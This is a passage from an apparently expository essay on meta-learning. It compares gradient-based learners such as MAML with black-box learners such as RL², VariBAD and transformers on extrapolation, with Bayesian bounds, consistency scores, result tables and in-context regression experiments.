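Noisy tasks cause a different problem. Suppose that every coin in training has a probability of heads between 0 and 0.5, and the test coin lands heads 90% of the time. A fair coin could produce any sequence of flips, so Bayes's rule still gives an answer. But the posterior can only concentrate on the fairest coins in the prior, so the predicted probability of heads converges to 0.5. The average log loss is then 1 bit per flip, compared with 0.47 bits for someone who knew the coin's bias, and more flips don't close the gap. A trained network might do even worse. A fair coin gives 45 or more heads in 50 flips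 less than once in 400 million sequences, so the network would have seen essentially no histories like this one in training. The earlier example of the mean avoided this problem because its normal prior gave some weight to every part of the number line.

For a finite or countable list of tasks, Ortega and colleagues give a bound that shows how much the prior matters. If the true task $\theta^*$ has prior probability $P(\theta^*)$, the Bayesian predictor's total excess loss, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is at most

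$$-\log P(\theta^*)$$

The bound holds because the Bayesian predictor averages over all the tasks, so the probability it gives to any sequence is at least $P(\theta^*)$ times the probability under the true task. If the true task has a prior probability of one in a million, the predictor's total log loss is at most 20 bits higher than if it had known the task, however long the sequence. If the prior probability is zero, the bound is infinite.

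An ideal learner therefore incurs little extra loss on rare tasks, which is a good reason to train on as wide a range of tasks as possible. A real network may still do badly on a task that appeared once in a million draws, because the bound applies only to exact Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues assume throughout that the true task belongs to the training class, and they leave generalisation beyond it as an open problem.

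### What gradient steps miss when data are scarce

In a toy problem from Beck and colleagues, an agent has to find a hidden goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. Suppose that the only reward comes from reaching the goal. In reinforcement learning, MAML's inner loop usually runs $K$ episodes with a fixed policy $\pi_\theta$ and then estimates a gradient from them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

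$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $R_k$ is the total reward in episode $k$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken in each state. The step makes actions from well-rewarded episodes more likely.

If no episode reaches the goal, every $R_k$ is zero, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. But the failed episodes ruled out parts of the circle, and a recurrent agent can learn to use that information. It can search one stretch of the circle, move on to the next within the same episode, and, once it has found the goal, go straight there in later episodes.

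The gradient is also noisy even when rewards arrive. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Designers can reduce the noise, for example by subtracting a typical reward from each $R_k$ or by rewarding partial progress, but this kind of inner loop still has to finish a batch of episodes before it can change its behaviour.

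Beck and colleagues distinguish meta-reinforcement-learning problems where initial exploration doesn't count towards the score from those where rewards count from the first step. MAML gathers data with its unadapted policy, which only takes time in the first kind of problem but lowers the score with every episode in the second. The best policy generally depends on the whole history of the task so far, or on a summary of it, and a black-box agent can learn such a policy directly.

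A fast start doesn't guarantee continued learning, though. Hoppmann and Scholz find that on several simulated movement and robot-arm benchmarks, RL² improves slightly at first and then hardly learns anything more. This fits the trade-off Beck and colleagues describe, in which meta-learning makes learning on new tasks more efficient but requires much more training data and loses some generality. But they allow that the narrowness of black-box methods may not be inherent, so broader training might reduce it.

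### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested this by turning MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into millions of tasks. For each task, they multiplied every image by the same random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. In one task, the scrambled threes might all have the label 7, and in another the label 2. A transformer then worked through a sequence of 100 scrambled images, predicting each image's label before receiving the correct one.

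Across many such tasks, scrambling removes almost everything a network could learn about digits in advance. The entries of the matrix are independent Gaussian numbers, so the distribution of the scrambled images depends on the originals only through their pairwise inner products, which measure how similar the images are. The shuffled labels have no fixed meaning. A procedure that works across all these tasks therefore has to rely on similarity, for instance by finding earlier images that resemble the new one and favouring their labels, and it could also work on images of other things.

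The number of training tasks determined what the transformer learned. With few tasks, it memorised them all, and its accuracy didn't improve during a sequence. With more tasks, its accuracy did improve as it saw examples, but only on tasks from training, because it was using the examples to identify which known task it faced. It also improved on new scramblings, and even on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, but only with a large enough network and at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) training tasks.

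The change was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times at each of several task counts. Near the threshold, around 6,000 tasks in this experiment, almost every run ended up either memorising or learning generally. The same training setup could therefore produce either kind of learner, depending on the random seed.

For the main comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained the meta-learners on scrambled MNIST and tested them on several datasets. Each learner saw 99 labelled examples and then predicted the label of the next one, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time.

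| Learner | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent without meta-learning | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

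On clothing and Japanese characters, neither of which appeared in training, the transformer beat both gradient-based learners by more than 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that black-box learners can work on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. All the learners did badly on the photographs and house numbers, where similarity between raw pixels is a poor guide to what a picture shows. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, the transformer reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

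The comparison put gradient descent at a disadvantage, however, because the gradient-based learners took one step per example in a single pass through the data and couldn't benefit from revisiting examples. MAML also did worse on MNIST than gradient descent without meta-learning. Its outer loop could in principle have found a starting point at least as good as an ordinary one, so I think this result reflects poor training here rather than a limit of the design. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML mostly works by reusing features, which helps less when every task scrambles the pixels differently.

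The results also don't favour removing all built-in structure. VSML, which did best on every dataset in the table, also learns in context, but consists of many small LSTMs that share the same weights. The ordinary LSTM did worst on almost all of the datasets. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to memory. They found that different architectures with the same amount of memory for a task performed about equally well, and that the number of weights was a poorer predictor of performance. An LSTM has to fit everything it has learned into a state of fixed size, while a transformer's memory grows with each example.

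The transformer's generality was also limited to small datasets. Training and testing on longer sequences improved its accuracy, but Kirsch and colleagues left testing it on sequences longer than those in training to future work. Their experiments therefore show that it can learn from unfamiliar datasets, but not that it is consistent.

### Mixed results on sine curves, photographs and robots

Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, returned to the original sine-curve problem. They trained an LSTM on 70,000 curves and tested it on 2,000 new ones from the same range of amplitudes and phases. They report that the LSTM outperformed MAML, although with 20 points per curve MAML was slightly ahead, with a mean squared error of 0.005 against 0.007. The Bayesian argument would lead us to expect a black-box learner to win when it has few points from a familiar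 range.

On image classification, the LSTM fell behind MAML. On Omniglot, some training runs stayed at chance accuracy. Huisman and colleagues suggest two causes. An LSTM processes its examples in sequence, so their order affects the result when it shouldn't. It also has to use the same internal state to represent images and to carry out the learning, although these tasks may need networks of different complexity. Averaging the LSTM's states over all the examples removed the first problem and clearly improved accuracy on Omniglot.

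To fix the second problem, they built OP-LSTM, in which an LSTM changes the weights of a separate network that makes the predictions. Each example changes a layer's weights by a matrix of the form $hb^{\top}$, where $b$ is the layer's input activations. This is the same rank-one form as a gradient step, except that $h$ comes from the trained LSTM instead of from the error signal.

Huisman and colleagues then trained on photographs of general objects and tested on photographs of birds, and did the same in reverse. OP-LSTM beat MAML and the other baselines by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. They call the comparison with MAML illustrative, because they tuned their own method but used published settings for MAML. The result also only partly supports black-box learning, because OP-LSTM changes the prediction network's weights on every new task.

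Results in reinforcement learning are mixed too. Hoppmann and Scholz discuss experiments from *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), which introduced a transformer agent called TrMRL and compared it with MAML, RL² and VariBAD, a recurrent agent that explicitly estimates which task it faces. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, MAML's success rate reached almost 100%, VariBAD's varied between 50% and 80%, and TrMRL did worse than VariBAD.

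The black-box agents did much better on HalfCheetahVel, where a simulated running robot has to match a target speed that it can infer only from its rewards. Training used target speeds between 0 and 3, and the out-of-range test used 20 targets between 3 and 4, with three random seeds. In their review, Hoppmann and Scholz put MAML's reward near −500 and the memory-based agents' near −100, where zero would be perfect. The scores were originally published only as a graph, and the review's readings of it vary. Elsewhere in the review, they put MAML no better than −400, RL² at about −150, and VariBAD between −100 and −300.

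The 2022 experiments allowed only six episodes per task for adaptation within the training range, and no separate number is reported for the out-of-range test. MAML used 20 episodes for a single gradient step in Finn and colleagues' original experiments with this robot. MAML also scored far below the memory-based agents within the training range, at about −150 compared with −25, so extrapolation alone can't explain its poor score outside the range.

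MAML may have barely adapted in either test, because its scores are close to those of a robot that always runs at 1.5, the middle of the training range. In Finn and colleagues' version of the task, an episode lasts 200 steps, and each step lowers the score by the difference between the robot's speed and the target. If the later experiments used the same settings, and we ignore the time the robot needs to accelerate, this robot would average −150 within the range and −400 on the faster targets. A robot that always ran at 3, the fastest speed in training, would average −100 on the faster targets, about what the best memory-based agents scored. Those agents may simply have run at the top speed they had learned, like the sine-curve learner that never predicts a height above 5. That speed is a much better first guess than MAML's, but the scores are no evidence that the black-box agents could have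 learned to run any faster with more episodes.

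## The case that what matters is whether the weights keep changing

A black-box learner's weights can keep changing on new tasks. RL², for example, is a recurrent network trained by gradient descent, and anyone with a new task and its rewards can train it further, much as MAML updates its own weights. On this view, black-box learners extrapolate badly because people stop updating their weights after training, not because of their architecture.

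Xiong and colleagues tested this idea directly in 2021, which Finn and Levine's comparison of MAML with SNAIL had not done. They trained MAML, RL² and VariBAD on one range of reinforcement-learning tasks and then adapted each to tasks from another range. They tested RL² and VariBAD both with frozen weights and with gradient updates to the whole agent. In VariBAD, those updates change both the policy and a separate encoder, which learns to predict the environment and gives the policy a summary of the task.

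### Measuring adaptation with a finite budget

Consistency, in Finn's sense, is about unlimited data, so Xiong and colleagues needed something they could measure in a finite experiment. Let $R_0$ be the return (total reward per episode) of a network with random weights. Let $R_{\text{scratch}}$ be that network's return after training on the new task for a fixed number of frames, or time steps, and let $R_{\text{meta}}$ be the return of the meta-trained agent after it adapts to the same task. Then

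$$\text{consistency score} = \frac{R_{\text{meta}} - R_0}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_0}$$

Suppose a random network gets −100, training from scratch brings it to −20, and the meta-trained agent reaches −40. The score is then 60/80, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the agent ends up as good as one trained from scratch, 0 means it is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score means it is worse than an untrained network.

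The consistency rate measures speed. If $T$ is the number of frames an agent needs to reach its best return, then

$$\text{consistency rate} = \frac{T_{\text{scratch}}}{T_{\text{meta}}}$$

A rate of 2 means that the meta-trained agent needed half as many frames. Xiong and colleagues counted the frames needed to reach 98% of the best return on a smoothed learning curve. The rate is misleading without the score, because an agent that settles quickly on a bad policy also has a high rate.

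Both measures compare each algorithm with itself. RL²'s score uses RL² trained from scratch as its baseline, and MAML's uses MAML's own network and training method. VariBAD can therefore score higher than MAML without collecting more reward.

### The tasks and their budgets

The simplest tasks use the earlier toy problem of a hidden goal on a circle around the agent's starting point, here with a radius of 1. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. Xiong and colleagues divided the circle into quarters, trained on goals in one quarter and tested on goals in another. A sparse version gives no reward until the agent is within a set distance of the goal.

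The other tasks use simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, trained on speeds from one of six ranges between −3 and 3, with negative speeds meaning backwards. It then had to match speeds from a different range, or run as far as possible in a given direction. The largest shift changed the robot's body from the half-cheetah to a four-legged "ant", or the reverse. The ant has more inputs and joints, so Xiong and colleagues padded the cheetah's inputs with zeros.

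| Tasks | Frames of meta-training | Frames on each new task |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 10 million (MAML), 5 million (RL², VariBAD) | 2 million |
| Sparse navigation | 20 million | 5 million |
| Cheetah speed | 10 million | 2 million |
| Cheetah speed to direction | 10 million | 5 million |
| Cheetah to ant, or ant to cheetah | 20 million | 10 million |

These are large adaptation budgets. Two million frames amount to 20,000 navigation episodes of 100 steps each, or 10,000 robot running episodes of 200 steps each.

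### What gradient updates changed

The scores below are averages over all the pairs of training and test ranges that differ, with three random seeds.

| Learner | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Cheetah speed to direction | Cheetah to or from ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
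| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With frozen weights, neither black-box learner scored above 0.27 on any task. The negative navigation scores are about what we would expect from an agent that heads for the goals from training. An untrained network wanders near the centre, roughly 1 unit from any goal. An agent that runs straight to the middle of its training quarter ends up, on average, 1.57 units from a goal in the other three quarters. If training from scratch brings the distance close to zero, this agent scores about −0.57, close to RL²'s −0.49. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt through their context, uses the term "mode collapse" for this kind of failure, where an agent responds to several hidden situations with one familiar behaviour.

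Gradient updates raised every frozen score. VariBAD with updates matched or beat MAML on four of the five sets of tasks, which is good evidence that freezing the weights caused most of VariBAD's failure. RL² is weaker evidence, because even with updates it beat MAML only on sparse navigation. When the robot's body changed, MAML scored 0.91 and both updated black-box learners did clearly worse. So the architecture, or the way each agent was trained, still made some difference once all the weights could change.

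The frozen agents also had much less data. Xiong and colleagues note that RL² and VariBAD normally adapt within a few episodes, whereas the updated versions had thousands. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a frozen agent would have kept improving over two million frames.

None of the average scores in the table is above 1, so meta-training did not generally improve final performance on tasks outside its range, though it sometimes sped up learning. On the cheetah's speed tasks, starting from the meta-trained weights was usually faster than starting from scratch if the new speeds were closer to the training speeds than to standing still. By this rule, an agent trained at speeds of 1 to 2 should learn speeds of 2 to 3 faster than a new network would, but an agent trained at 2 to 3 should learn speeds of 0 to 1 more slowly. In dense navigation, the updated black-box learners learned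 more slowly than networks trained from scratch on most of the unfamiliar quarters.

### When no reward ever arrives

MAML's score of 0.00 on sparse navigation shows that allowing the weights to change isn't enough. The agent searched only in the direction where it had found goals in training. It never reached a reward, so its policy gradient was exactly zero and its weights stayed the same through five million frames.

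The black-box learners whose weights were updated did somewhat better because parts of them could learn without reward. Xiong and colleagues studied a VariBAD agent that had trained on goals to the left and now had to go right. With frozen weights, it followed a fixed path to the left. Once the updates began, it moved around at random and sometimes ended up on the right. Its encoder was learning to predict the new environment, which changed the input to the policy. Its critic, a network that predicts future reward, was also changing. A critic trained on left-hand goals predicts reward there, and when none arrives, the prediction error can alter the policy.

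This kind of exploration depends mostly on luck, and scores of 0.42 and 0.29 are still poor. The exploration also has little to do with recurrence. The MAML agent in these experiments lacked the components that kept VariBAD's weights changing, and a version of MAML with a learned critic might have escaped too.

### Continuing the outer loop instead

Xiong and colleagues also continued each learner's meta-training on many tasks from the new range, rather than adapting it to a single new task, and then tested it on unseen tasks from that range. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned to adapt to cities in one country and has to prepare for cities in another. The baseline was a learner meta-trained from scratch on the new range.

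| Learner | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Cheetah speed to direction | Cheetah to or from ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| RL² | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| VariBAD | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.66 |

VariBAD beat MAML in every case, and RL² beat MAML in all but the change of body. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the black-box learners benefited from more varied experience, which trains their encoders to tell tasks apart instead of overfitting to one. This is encouraging for black-box learning, but it doesn't show whether these learners can adapt to a single unfamiliar task, because the extra training used as many frames as the original meta-training and required many tasks from the new range.

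Constant updating can hurt performance on familiar tasks. When Xiong and colleagues left gradient updates on for tasks within the training range, VariBAD's performance dipped slightly, most visibly on sparse navigation. A designer who wants the best performance on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would have to detect when a task is unfamiliar, which is the same difficulty as choosing the number of gradient steps in the earlier example of estimating a mean.

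### Fine-tuning without any meta-learning

If meta-learners adapt to new tasks mainly because their weights keep changing, the network may not need meta-training at all. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn from images. They trained a network on many tasks at once by ordinary reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it on each new task. They compared this with the meta-learner Reptile, a gradient-based method similar to MAML but without the second derivatives, and with two black-box meta-learners with frozen weights, RL² and PEARL. PEARL computes a summary of the task from recent experience and gives it to its policy.

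On Coinrun, a video game with generated levels, the agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had two million steps on each of 20 new ones. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning did best. Reptile also improved on the new levels but reached lower scores. RL², whose weights were frozen, did not improve, even with the same two million steps. This helps fill the gap that Xiong and colleagues left, because here the frozen learner had plenty of data.

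On RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the agents trained on ten tasks and were tested on an eleventh. Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile and much better than training from scratch. PEARL started at about the same level as fine-tuning and Reptile but did not improve. It also failed to adapt to new Atari games over 100,000 steps. But on Atari, training from scratch was competitive with the other methods, so updating the weights of a pretrained network offered no reliable advantage, perhaps because the games have too little in common.

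These results seem to conflict with Finn and Levine's finding that an ordinary pretrained network overfitted when they fine-tuned it on unfamiliar sine curves. The different amounts of data and training probably explain this. A starting point trained for adaptation should matter a lot with five data points and much less with two million steps.

The black-box learners may also have failed for reasons unrelated to frozen weights. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single image. They suggest that PEARL never learned to make a useful summary of past experience because it didn't need one during training. RLBench and Atari provided at most ten training tasks, whereas Kirsch and colleagues' transformer needed thousands before it learned to learn.

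### Changing the part that matters

A learner can run gradient descent on a new task and still fail if the results pass through a frozen network. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, designed a learner called MIER around this problem. Part of it is a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The model also takes a short context vector $\phi$ as input, and on a new task gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to improve the predictions:

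$$\phi' = \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi L(D, \phi)$$

Here $D$ is the experience from the new task, and $L$ is the model's prediction error. A policy then acts on the current state and the adapted context $\phi'$. This works well for tasks from the training range. On an unfamiliar task, gradient descent may find a good $\phi'$ that is unlike any the policy was trained on, and a frozen policy can respond to it arbitrarily. Mendonca and colleagues therefore say that adapting the context alone is not consistent.

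MIER addresses this by continuing to train the policy as well. In some tests, it first adjusts the rest of the model. It then takes states stored from the training tasks, lets the current policy choose actions in them, and uses the adapted model to predict what would happen in the new task. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on these synthetic experiences. The model predicts only one step ahead, so its errors don't build up over long predicted sequences. The cheetah-speed tests used only 200 time steps of data from each new task, the length of one episode.

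Mendonca and colleagues trained a half-cheetah on speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second and tested it on speeds from 2.5 to 3. Their method, MIER, beat all the methods they compared it with, including MAML and PEARL. It also did best when an ant trained to run in directions across three-quarters of a circle had to run towards the last quarter. In another test, they reversed the controls of an ant joint that had always worked normally in training. Context adaptation alone did about as well as PEARL, and adding the synthetic experience improved the result. All the methods had the same amount of meta-training data, usually 1.5 million steps. This is a reasonable test of efficiency, but it put MAML at a disadvantage, since MAML can't reuse old data and normally trains for much longer.

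### Learning that continues outside the weights

*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) improves a black-box learner on unfamiliar tasks without changing its weights. It adds an ordinary reinforcement-learning routine to a transformer version of RL², and this routine runs alongside the transformer on each new task. The routine uses the agent's experience so far to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The transformer receives these estimates as extra inputs, along with a count of how often it has tried each action.

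The routine doesn't depend on the meta-training distribution. If the agent tries every action in every state often enough, the estimates converge to the right values for any task of this type, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest value then behaves optimally. They are also a compact summary. For a slot machine that either pays 1 or nothing, and that has paid an average of $Q$ over $N$ plays, the probability of the observed outcomes under a true payout rate $p$ is

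$$p^{QN}(1-p)^{N-QN}$$

so $Q$ and $N$ contain everything that the history says about $p$. With other kinds of payout some information is lost, which is one reason for the transformer to keep reading the raw history too.

On unfamiliar slot machines, the improvement was small, from an average reward of 430.2 to 434.9 over 500 plays. It was much larger on randomly generated decision problems with long adaptation budgets, where RL³ kept improving as the budget grew while the transformer version of RL² got worse. Bhatia and colleagues also trained agents to navigate grids where they sometimes slipped sideways, then removed most of the slipping. Both agents scored higher on the easier grids, but RL³ gained 80% more points than RL².

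RL³ is a problem for a literal reading of the third position, because its weights never change during a new task. Instead, a hand-written rule keeps updating a table of values. The transformer doesn't have to use the table, though, and it could misinterpret values unlike those in training, so the combined agent has no guarantee of consistency. The experiments were also small, with at most 169 squares in a grid, and the agent was always given its position.

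### METTA's held-out task families

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, offer the most recent test of weights that change during a task. METTA contains a memory that is itself a small network $f_M$. At each time step, frozen layers turn the latest state, action and reward into two vectors, $k_t$ and $v_t$, and the memory's weights $M$ take a gradient step towards predicting one from the other:

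$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_M \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The designers specified the form of this loss, but meta-training determines what $k_t$ and $v_t$ contain. The memory's weights reset to their starting values at the beginning of each episode. To carry information between episodes, METTA stores a summary of each one and attends to these summaries in later episodes.

Najar and colleagues tested METTA on ML10 and ML45, two collections of tasks from the Meta-World robot-arm benchmark. Agents train on 10 families of tasks in ML10 and 45 in ML45, and are tested on families left out of training. Averaged over five seeds, METTA succeeded on more than 50% of attempts at the held-out families and led the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. These are strong results for task extrapolation, and the agent adapts without any gradient step on its reward.

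But the changing weights don't explain the success on ML10, because the results barely changed when Najar and colleagues switched off the memory's updates. The agent can see its goal in ML10, and they suggest it mainly has to recognise which family of task it faces. Removing the summaries of earlier episodes had a larger effect, cutting success on the held-out families to around 30%.

The updates mattered on tasks where the agent had to discover something hidden. In Push, a task where the robot can't see the goal, METTA was much more successful with the updates on, even in the first episode. Without them, it improved over 25 episodes but never caught up. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, switching off the updates also caused a large drop in performance. These tests used new goals or starting points within a familiar family of tasks, so they are stronger evidence that changing the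 weights is a good form of memory than that it helps the agent extrapolate.

METTA's updates also differ from the ones that let RL² and VariBAD recover. Xiong and colleagues trained the whole agent on the new task's rewards, so lower loss meant a better policy. METTA's memory, however, can predict $v_t$ perfectly while its frozen policy chooses the wrong actions. The objective used to update the weights therefore matters at least as much as whether they change.

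### Replies from the two earlier positions

Someone who favours gradient descent in the inner loop can accept most of this. The updates that helped the black-box learners recover were ordinary gradient descent on the task's own reward, which is what Finn and Levine wanted an inner loop to contain. The remaining disagreement is about the starting weights. MAML's outer loop trains them for later updates, while RL²'s does not, and MAML's lead when the robot's body changed fits the idea that this training helps. Mandi and colleagues' results are evidence against that idea, because ordinary pretraining did as well as Reptile or better when the budget was large.

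A defender of black-box learning can object that two million frames is a strange amount of experience to allow when testing a method designed to adapt in a few episodes. A household robot can't practise a new task 10,000 times. Frozen learners may also do better with different training or better inputs. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that trained on six types of grid-world task and generalised to four new types through its context. Like RL³, the method feeds an estimate of value back to the policy. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* attributes several common failures to how designers select and store the context, rather than to the kind of policy.

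Updating can also damage what a network already does well. *RECALL* (2026) reports on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After fine-tuning on newly collected data alone, the best checkpoint from one dataset succeeded on 56.4% of attempts at the tasks it was meant to retain, but only 0.4% at the tasks the new data came from. Mixing in the old data prevented the collapse. MAML avoids lasting damage by returning to its starting weights before each task, but a designer who wants an agent to accumulate skills can't reset the weights this way.

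The reply about budgets also has a weakness. Even if black-box learners need only a few episodes on familiar tasks, a designer would want them to keep learning when a few aren't enough, and training them to do so is hard. Beck and colleagues write that RL² could in principle learn over much longer periods, but that optimising a recurrent network over millions of time steps was beyond the state of the art. For broad ranges of tasks with little in common, they find that researchers usually build on standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which can in principle solve any task given enough interaction, and use meta-learning to speed them up.

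## Can varied training tasks make a learned algorithm extrapolate

The three positions differ first on what varied training can achieve. Mishra and colleagues propose learning the whole algorithm from data, which helps with unfamiliar tasks only if training on enough different tasks produces an algorithm that no longer depends on them. Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on scrambled digits, and it then classified clothing. This suggests that such an algorithm can be learned, but nobody can say how far clothing is from digits. Regression problems avoid this difficulty because researchers can set the exact distance between training and test tasks and know the right answer.

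### A test bed with a known best answer

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the standard setup. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of 20 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution. Each input $x$ is also a vector of 20 numbers, and its label is $y = w \cdot x$. The transformer reads a prompt of inputs and labels and predicts each label before reading it. Every training prompt has a new $w$, so memorising tasks doesn't help.

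Without noise, least squares recovers $w$ exactly from 20 examples. On new tasks from the training distribution, the trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

To test extrapolation, researchers change one of three things after training:

- A task shift changes the distribution of $w$. In the sine-curve problem, an amplitude of 8 is a task shift.
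- An input shift changes the $x$ values in the examples, and usually the query as well.
- A query shift changes only the $x$ that needs a prediction, such as $x = 7$ on a familiar sine curve.

### The gradient step inside an attention layer

An attention layer scores each example by how well it matches the query, then adds up the examples' values, weighted by those scores. Ordinary attention first passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores, which makes it simple enough to compare with gradient descent.

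Suppose a learner starts at $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step on the average squared error over $n$ examples, halved for convenience. All its predictions are zero at the start, so the gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. After a step of size $\eta$, the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A linear attention layer can compute the same sum. Its input has one token for each example, containing $x_i$ and $y_i$, and a query token containing $x_q$ and a zero. If the layer's weights select the $x$ part of each token for scoring and the $y$ part as the value, example $i$ gets the score $x_i \cdot x_q$ and the layer adds up $y_i(x_i \cdot x_q)$. One more weight supplies the factor $\eta/n$. Von Oswald and colleagues gave such a construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and their trained layers came close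 to it. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) give a similar construction in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, but warn against using it to explain practical transformers, which also have softmax, normalisation and many layers.

The step size $\eta$ is now a fixed weight, and its best value depends on the size of the training inputs. With one input of variance $s$, the average of $x_i y_i$ approaches $ws$ as examples accumulate, so the layer has to divide by roughly $s$ to recover $w$. For training prompts of $N$ pairs, the best step size is

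$$\eta = \frac{N}{(N+2)\,s}$$

which matches Zhang and colleagues' formula when the variance is 1. If the test inputs have a different variance $s'$, the prediction approaches $\frac{N}{N+2}\cdot\frac{s'}{s}$ of the correct value. Extra examples don't correct this, because the layer never measures $s'$.

| Shift | Example | Effect on one trained linear attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Slope eight times larger | Labels and prediction both grow eightfold, so the relative error is unchanged |
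| Query | Query twice as large | Answer and prediction both double, so the relative error is unchanged |
| Input | All inputs twice as large | Predictions are 3.85 times too large after training on 50 pairs |

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that, for inputs of any dimension, a trained layer tolerates shifts in the task and the query but not in the example inputs. Their result assumes that the training tasks point in every direction.

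Least squares handles all three shifts because it divides by the average square of the inputs it has received. Attention can do this too. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear attention that computes the exact least-squares answer for simple regression. But, as with Finn and Levine's theorem about MAML, the existence of suitable weights doesn't mean that training will find them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also draws this distinction. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that trained transformers' squared error stopped falling at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, even when the examples fully determined the answer. An error that small rarely matters in practice, but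 a network running least squares or many steps of gradient descent would have a much smaller one.

### Variety that fills the gaps

Early work measured variety by the number of training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues varied the number of distinct vectors $w$ in training. Whether a transformer learned to solve new tasks depended on that number, and problems with more dimensions required more tasks. The new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment tested whether the network had learned to learn, not whether it could extrapolate.

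In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much the training tasks differed. They placed every $w$ on a sphere in ten dimensions and drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. A cap with a half-angle of 15° contains only tasks close to the pole, a 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. They trained transformers on caps of twelve sizes, with prompts of 50 examples, and tested each transformer on tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

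When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those near the opposite pole, more than 50° from the nearest training task. The threshold stayed near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers, and for problems with as few as three dimensions. Adding noise to the labels raised it to about 135°. Similar changes occurred in a classification problem, at about 135°, and in small nonlinear networks, at about 60° or 135° depending on how the experimenters sampled the networks' weights.

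In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. In three dimensions the same cap covers only 75%, yet the threshold barely moved, so the cap's size alone can't explain the threshold.

The number of tasks mattered as well. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models with between 4 and 2,048 tasks per cap and found three outcomes. Some models fitted their training tasks but failed on all others, some solved new tasks only from within the cap, and some solved tasks from the whole sphere. The number of tasks needed depended on the size of the cap, and vice versa, so neither had a single threshold.

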